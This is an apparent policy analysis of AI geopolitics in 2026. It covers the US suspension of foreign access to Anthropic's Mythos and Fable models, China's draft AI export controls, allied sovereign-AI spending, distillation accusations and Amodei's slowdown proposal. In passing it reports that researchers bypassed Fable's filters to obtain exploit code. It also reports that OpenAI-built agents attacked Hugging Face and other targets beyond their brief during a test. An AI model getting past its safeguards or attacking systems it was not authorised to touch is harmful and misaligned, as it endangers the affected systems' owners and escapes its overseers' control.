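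Anthropic then reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some that ran power, water or health services. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, a government without access faced only a delay, though its computers might be exposed in the meantime.

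On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, with filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

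The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the government had withdrawn Fable over something a Chinese model could also do. That argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

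President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Some people in the industry therefore saw the June order as a punishment, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. The order's text would help to settle the question, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted.

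Officials said they worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might misuse the models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and, since September 2025, Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. A Chinese agency could still have used a false identity or a front company, and the order would have made that harder. But the order mainly affected people who had been using the models legally, many of them in allied countries. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

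The order also applied export controls in a new way. These controls normally cover the transfer of a technology, such as a chip design or a model's weights. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended them to the use of a model that stayed on American servers. Foreign customers learned that the US government might claim the same power over any American model they relied on.

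On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside computing power for official testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes these promises as part of an uneasy truce. Foreign partners did not regain Mythos 5 at the same time. A week later only approved American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

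### Why Mythos frightened Chinese officials

Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to two people quoted in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In August, Stan reported the same fear in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and contrasted it with China's public support for open, widely shared AI.

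The fear was reasonable even if Anthropic and its partners wanted only to repair software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, its Chinese users receive the update too, and the Linux Foundation's work protects the many Chinese systems built on Linux. But China has spent years replacing American programs in government offices and state companies with Chinese ones, which no Glasswing partner had a reason to repair. An American agency with Mythos could search the Chinese programs for flaws, but their makers could not use Mythos to find the flaws first. China replaced American software partly for security, but doing so may have left its offices more exposed.

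Anthropic's promises to the US government probably made the problem worse. The company agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, set up under an executive order of 2 June. Such a body can speed up repairs, but a Chinese official could also see it as a way for American intelligence agencies to learn of flaws before anyone repairs them. Since 2021 China has similarly required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. Each government can describe its own system as defensive and has grounds to distrust the other's, which creates a security dilemma, possibly of the kind that Jervis thought most dangerous.

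Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, argued that China needed to develop its own Mythos. Zhou had a commercial interest in this, since 360 is a major supplier to the Chinese government. But people with nothing to sell were worried too, and by October other Chinese companies were trying to build equivalents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

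Chinese laboratories would probably have reached similar abilities without the example of Mythos. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at finding software flaws came with its skill at programming, and every leading laboratory wants its models to program well. Mythos may still have changed how soon Chinese companies tested their models' ability to find flaws and how much they invested in it. It also gave the American and Chinese governments a reason to talk about AI accidents and attacks, which they agreed to do in September.

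### China's limits on exporting its own models

Between early June and early July, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times reported that officials discussed open-weight models as well as closed ones. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the ministry also wanted to keep training data and chip designs in China.

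The proposal that the government published on 16 October was milder than those discussions had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. A large model would need permission if it met any one of three tests, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes from an account linked to the state broadcaster:

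- its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The thresholds for training operations and parameters are high for a Chinese model. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, with about a thirtieth as many operations, and V3 has a third as many parameters. The ranking test is likely to matter more, because it could cover an efficient model that falls below both thresholds. R1 might well have met it in January 2025. But the draft does not specify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), so developers cannot be sure in advance whether a new model will need a licence.

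China would also ban exports of models trained on what it calls "core data", and of AI agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. The proposed rules on cybersecurity tools most closely resemble the Mythos case. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws. The commerce ministry said systems that can write malicious software on their own could threaten critical infrastructure. China has good reason to fear its own open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can use it against Chinese targets.

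Under China's draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, thought this showed that China preferred to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. The American order of June instead stopped foreigners from using models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. China's approach is better for keeping customers. It also resembles the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States had dropped. That rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it exempted open-weight models, whereas China's draft has no general exemption for them.

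Some of China's measures were in force by early December 2026 and others were not.

| Measure | Status | Did it begin before Mythos? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to export certain AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation | In force since August 2020 | Yes |
| Limits on foreign travel by leading AI staff | In use, and extended to more people at private companies by July 2026 | Yes, in early 2025 |
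| Order to Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus | Issued in April 2026 | Yes, the review began in January |
| Tighter rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data | Issued in early June 2026 | No, but they came shortly before the American order |
| Registration of some transfers of technology abroad | In force since 16 October 2026 | No |
| Bans and limits on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with public comments due by 15 November 2026 | No |
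| Penalties for AI leaks under the national security law, and limits on who may fund start-ups | Discussed in June and July 2026 | No |

The registration rule applies when a Chinese company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use there or lets a foreigner gain control of it. By 22 October two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and obtained rights to release their models openly and license them overseas, according to the same state-linked account. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories were still asking whether the rules covered training or running a model on a foreign company's servers, a common way around the shortage of chips.

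### Was Mythos the cause?

The Chinese government denied that its draft was aimed at anyone. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported the official position that the revision was routine. The draft also covers 17 technologies unrelated to AI models, including ways of making solar panels, which a government responding only to Mythos would have had no reason to add. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explained the revision differently, saying that China used to depend on imported technology and now has its own to protect.

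That explanation is convincing for most of the measures. Until DeepSeek released R1, few foreign companies wanted Chinese models or the people who made them. By the end of 2025, Meta was willing to pay $2 billion for Manus, which its founders had started in China and moved to Singapore. China opened its review of that sale three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Chinese officials were protecting what China had gained, and they would probably have blocked the sale whatever American laboratories released that spring.

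American pressure had also shaped China's catalogue of restricted exports long before Mythos. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to take effect in 45 days. Three weeks after the order, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, China added personalised recommendation, the technology on which TikTok depends, to the catalogue. The listing let Beijing veto any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

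Mythos and the June order probably still had some effect. The cybersecurity entries are hard to explain without Mythos, and the two people who described official fears of it were discussing the same ministry meetings. The case for the order is weaker. Chinese legal experts had already proposed in May that China keep its most sensitive frontier models at home or bar their public release, and the ministry's meetings began at about the same time as the order. At most, the order made restrictions easier to argue for, because Washington could hardly object to them.

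Fear of Mythos is also a poor reason for most of the export limits, because keeping Chinese models at home does not repair Chinese software. It could also reduce China's influence, since many foreign developers chose Chinese models because they could download them and run them on their own computers. If the best ones are available only through Chinese servers, customers will have to send their data to China, which is the reason many governments gave for banning DeepSeek's app.

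### Allies ask for access

Three days after the June order, the leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), and the European Union also takes part. The other leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, rather than denouncing the order or threatening to retaliate. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), G7 countries would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

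techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* attributes these discussions directly to the American order. This makes them one of the clearest side effects of the whole episode, though the allies had wanted Mythos before June as well. European governments were expected to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for the status of trusted partner, The National (2026) reported. President Emmanuel Macron of France also dealt with the companies themselves. He discussed European access with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and met Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). On the last day of the summit Macron predicted progress on access to Mythos within weeks, as Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported.

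The allies' requests don't seem to have ended the ban. Anthropic says the government lifted it after the company improved its filters, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. Countries that joined a scheme for trusted partners would in effect accept that Washington decides who may use an American model, and they would have more to lose in any later dispute over trade or defence. A scheme limited to the G7 would leave out other partners, such as South Korea and India.

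Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but within three days of the release the US government barred British citizens from using the model. The institute gives Britain early knowledge of what American models can do but no say over whether British companies can use them.

In Canada, Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that the order had sent shockwaves through the technology industry. The G7 Research Group, which studies the summits, saw signs at Evian that the other members wanted technological sovereignty even while they asked for American models.

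### What the sale of DeepMind cost Britain

Britain once had a leading AI laboratory of its own. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government did not try to stop the sale. The United States was an ally, the laboratory would stay in London, and few officials thought of AI as a matter of national security.

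In 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth criticised that decision in an essay called *AI Nationalism*. He doubted that Britain was better off than if DeepMind had stayed independent. He predicted that as AI became more important, governments would support their own companies, block foreign takeovers and restrict the movement of skilled people, and that an arms race would speed up. His predictions closely fit what China did in 2026, when it blocked the sale of Manus to an American company and limited its experts' travel. Britain had allowed the sale of DeepMind, a much more important laboratory.

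But an independent DeepMind might not have achieved as much. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. It also needed Google's computers. Without a rich owner, it might have remained a small research group or sold itself to another company, such as Facebook, which had also been interested. Britain kept the jobs and much of the scientific prestige, including a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins.

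Britain lost control of DeepMind, and for years this seemed to matter little. DeepMind's founders had obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the laboratory had tried for years to win more independence from Google and failed, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The British government had no vote on any of this. The June 2026 order showed a further risk. A similar US government order for Google's Gemini models could stop many of the people in London who help build them, including Hassabis, from using them.

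Britain has since given itself the power to stop such sales. Under a law in force since January 2022, buyers must notify the government before taking over a British company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. In 2023 the government put Hogarth in charge of the task force that grew into the AI Security Institute. But blocking the sale of a company like DeepMind in future would not give that company the billions of pounds a year it would need to keep up.

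### Sovereign AI

Allied governments had begun to pay for independent supplies of AI well before the June order. These are some of their larger commitments, with their approximate dollar values at the time.

| Government | Commitment | Date | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for very large AI data centres, as part of a €200 billion investment plan | February 2025 | $21 billion |
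| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | June 2025 | $700 million |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years for AI computing | 2024 | $1.4 billion |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion by 2030 for AI and chips | November 2024 | $65 billion |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won in the 2026 budget for AI | 2025 | $7 billion |
| India | ₹104 billion over five years for computing, models and start-ups | March 2024 | $1.25 billion |

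All of these decisions predate Mythos, so the order did not cause them. Some were industrial policy that governments would have adopted anyway, and much of the Japanese money is for chip factories. Others reflected an older distrust of American suppliers. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, in a less favoured group than others. In May 2025, news agencies reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

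Most of the programmes are far too small to produce a rival to Mythos. Canada's commitment is less than $300 million a year, and five American technology companies together invested that much about every six hours in 2025. Most of the new data centres will also run on Nvidia chips. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of them. A government that owns its data centre is better protected if a company switches off a model, but it still needs American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

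Sovereign AI therefore makes more sense as insurance than as an attempt to win a race. A government should be willing to pay up to

chance of a cut-off each year × loss that its own supply would prevent.

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $20 billion, and a national model somewhat weaker than the American ones would prevent half of that loss. If officials think the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year, the model is worth $200 million a year. If an event like the June order makes them raise the chance to 10%, it is worth $1 billion a year. The losses in June were probably small, because Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks and customers could use older Claude models or those of other companies, so the order mattered mainly as evidence about the risk of future cut-offs.

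The formula also explains why allies could ask Washington for access while building their own systems. A weaker national model can translate documents or help run a tax office during a cut-off. It can't find the flaws that Mythos finds, so allies have no substitute for cyber defence and have to ask Washington for access. On the evidence of summer 2026, allies moved closer to Washington for the most capable models and continued to hedge on everything else. They would probably hedge more if the United States kept withholding Mythos from foreign hospitals and power companies after American ones had used it to repair their systems.

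### Chinese models as a hedge

An open-weight Chinese model is the cheapest protection against losing access to American models, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Allied governments and companies were using such models before the order. India's technology minister announced in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which kept the data in the country. In January 2026, South Korean officials eliminated the internet company Naver from a contest for government support to build a sovereign model, partly because its entry relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver had reused the component because it was good and free, but the purpose of the contest was independence.

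The June order gave foreign customers another reason to use Chinese models, but it can't explain the models' popularity. AsiaOne attributes their spread since R1 to low prices and improving abilities, which also appeal to American customers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted attention in Silicon Valley because it came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

China is also an uncertain supplier. One week after Fable returned, news came out that Beijing was considering limits on China's best models. A company that had turned to Qwen or GLM because of the American order could keep the version it had, but it could no longer count on getting the next one.

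## Chinese models close in, July to December 2026

In mid-July 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba released models that came closer to the best American ones than many people in Washington had expected. Over the next five months, the US government accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models, made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad, and agreed with China on a channel for handling AI accidents. The head of Anthropic called for slowing AI development, but only as much as the American lead over China allowed.

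Also in July, during a security test, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in gave Americans a reason to be careful at a time when China's progress was pushing them to hurry. It is often hard to tell which of the two prompted a later decision.

### How far behind China was

Before July, Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. On 17 July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba released a new model at about the same time. On 22 July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". In late 2022,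 some experts had put the lead at three years or more. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, but Chow disclosed this, and American newspapers were also reporting that the gap had narrowed.

A gap measured in months can understate how long a Chinese laboratory will need to match the best American model. An analyst can measure the gap by finding the first American model that did as well as the new Chinese one and counting the time between the two releases. Suppose a Chinese model scores 70 on some test in July, and the first American model to score 70 came out in June. The gap is one month, even if the best American model already scores 80 and the Chinese laboratory will need half a year to match it.

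The lag in months also depends on how fast American models improve. A Chinese model that trails by 8 points is four months behind if American scores rise by 2 points a month, but only one month behind if they rise by 8. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Faster American progress may therefore explain part of the drop in the lag from months to weeks.

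Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that American laboratories withhold from general release, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. A Chinese model could be only weeks behind the generally available models but much further behind the best models that exist.

By early December the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, so the estimate of "weeks" was either true only briefly or too generous to China. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked American models in the top three places on its index in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). China did better among open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

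| Measure | Result | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between comparable models, July | Weeks, by Chow's account | United States, narrowly |
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in the first three places | United States |
| Two coding tests of open-weight models, early December | Kimi K3.1 Pro above Amazon's Ergo | China |
| Price | Chinese models often cheaper | China |

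China had thus made more progress in gaining influence over users than in building the best models. A company that needs a good, cheap model to answer customers' emails may not care who leads the index.

American officials already feared that China would get ahead in AI, and the July releases made that fear more urgent. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast the United States as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

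They also affected how Americans interpreted what China said. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and presented China as the leader of a new global order for the technology. *Red Kraken*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the speech as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. A country does gain influence by giving its models away, but that falls short of announcing a plan for domination.

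### Three questions for Washington

Chow reported that the American government had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the competition. By early December the government had taken steps related to all three questions but had apparently settled none of them.

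The US government had lifted its June order against foreign users and does not seem to have replaced it with a lasting rule about which foreigners may use which models. Companies still made most of these decisions. At the end of November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which kept the models from most Americans as well as from the Chinese.

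Western governments had restricted their own staff's use of Chinese models much more than private use, as with the 2025 measures against DeepSeek in the Pentagon and elsewhere. A broader US bill of June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese AI out of all federal agencies. That same month, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, and in July the Czech government banned the company's products from public administration. All of this happened at least half a year before Kimi K3.

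The United States does not appear to have imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models after the July releases. In December, Amazon marketed Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which it would have had little reason to do if American companies could no longer use them.

Supporters of a ban can point out that Chinese models follow Communist Party censorship on some subjects, may have weaker safeguards, and could contain hidden flaws that testers miss. But a ban would mostly hurt American businesses. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service assistant because it was good, fast and cheap. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can copy a downloaded model and rename it. Banning only government use avoids most of these problems, which may be why governments have preferred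 it.

The policy of promoting American AI abroad also predated Kimi K3. In July 2025 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Other American policies worked against it. The June order made American models look less reliable to foreign customers, and the chip rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for exports to several countries where American companies hoped to sell. Washington had reason to restrict access to its technology because it feared that a rival would copy it, but also to widen access because it feared losing customers.

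### The distillation dispute

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can be very effective. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The first, trained by the trial-and-error method used for R1, solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The second, trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1's help, solved about 73%. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to catch up, but by itself it is unlikely to put a laboratory ahead.

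On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling the models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the agencies called the efforts "aggressive, malicious" and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the targets.

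In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its records. If its figures are right, the three companies together held about 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as the number of examples DeepSeek had used on Alibaba's model, but DeepSeek's exchanges amounted to less than a fifth of the number of those examples. Copying from Claude may therefore have helped MiniMax and Moonshot considerably and DeepSeek much less.

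China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

The ministry was right that distillation is common, since developers everywhere train small models on their own larger ones. Distillation is also not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not serve China. Using thousands of false accounts is harder to defend as normal practice.

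People who agree that copying took place disagree about how much it helped Chinese models catch up. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American laboratories could widen the gap again by keeping their best models to themselves. But if distillation was only one of several factors, American companies would lose customers by withholding their models and slow China only a little.

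Mythos offers a partial test of whether Chinese progress depends on distillation, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations and few Chinese developers can have had a chance to copy it. If Chinese laboratories match its skill at finding software flaws within the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted in June, distillation is unlikely to be the main reason for their progress. If they match only the models they could access, the American official's view will look much stronger.

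### Amodei's case for a protected lead

Four days after the advisory, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

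His plan had three steps, which he thought need not come strictly in order:

1. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

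Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he argued that Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones run by AI. Democracies could therefore slow AI development only by the amount of their lead. To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

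These parts fit together only if the lead is long. Amodei thought that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, a lead of a few weeks would allow a few weeks of caution. *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, describes a long enough lead. In the better scenario, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, punishes distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and the United States gets a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, The Decoder reports, Chinese laboratories nearly catch up and the close race weakens safety standards. Anthropic wrote that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. The case for a slowdown of a year or more thus depends on controls that have yet to produce a lead that long.

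Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger more than he had shown it. He argued that a country whose models score higher on tests still needs minerals, components and trained soldiers to build and use drones. In his view, a Chinese lead would matter if it let China do something specific that the United States could not counter, such as disabling American weapons through a cyberattack.

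Bauschard also saw a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Communist Party. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who treated loss of control and Chinese domination as separate possibilities, both worth worrying about. Amodei's argument is weaker where it contrasts careless Chinese projects with careful American ones. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. R1 answered questions about biological weapons, which is some evidence that Chinese developers take less care, but R1 is a single model from early 2025.

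Another objection is that a large American lead, though it gives American laboratories time for safety work, might frighten China into acting before it is too late. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's third step partly answers this objection, but it is the step he was least sure would succeed.

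Critics also pointed to Anthropic's own interest in the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race made AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's position, and limits on Chinese companies would weaken its cheapest competitors. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it made people in China much harder to persuade.

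### Beijing's replies and Chinese researchers' anger

The Chinese government answered within two days. At a press conference on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

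Stan found it odd that a ministry would treat a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. But Amodei had cited Bessent in support, and in November the government adopted one of the measures he wanted, limits on renting chips abroad, though officials had already been pressing for them.

The state-run newspaper *Global Times* collected objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Science and Technology Daily, another state newspaper, had made much the same point in June about the May paper. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* attributed the company's position to its high prices, which it said were dozens of times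 DeepSeek's for the same amount of text.

Xiang's objection is the serious one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI unless both countries agree to limits. The United States would then bargain with its chip controls, whereas Amodei wanted to keep them in place during the talks. The threat only works if China believes the United States would relax the controls in return, and Trump's repeated changes to the chip rules have made that harder to believe.

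*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the proposed slowdown as a conspiracy that would benefit China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Within the same few days, Chinese state media condemned the proposal as a plan to contain China.

Some of the angriest reactions came from people who build AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely after 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips calculate quickly, and expected AI to write them as well as a human specialist within a year. Liu kept working because other companies would build such systems anyway. This is the reasoning behind an arms race, but Liu applied it to all competing companies, not to the United States in particular.

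Liu's remarks about Anthropic were far more hostile. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to provide it. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the best AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that most online comments supported Liu and that prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask Liu to remove it.

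According to Zhang, Chinese technologists had grown up with an international outlook and thought they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. They were now discovering that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Chinese political analysts tended to look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot, and underestimated how sincerely people like Amodei held their views. When Zhang explained those views to a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul, the acquaintance was baffled that there was no hidden motive behind them.

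One popular post and its comments cannot show what most Chinese researchers think, and people who disagreed may have kept quiet. Still, the reaction resembles the first stage of a spiral. Amodei proposed chip limits as protection against a dangerous rival, and people on the other side took them as proof of hostility. Their reaction matters because Chinese researchers would have to help design and carry out any joint safety measures. But the anger did not stop the Chinese government from reaching an agreement with the United States less than two weeks later.

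### The training delay as a test

Amodei's argument implies that a lead gives companies room to be careful, though they may not use it. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

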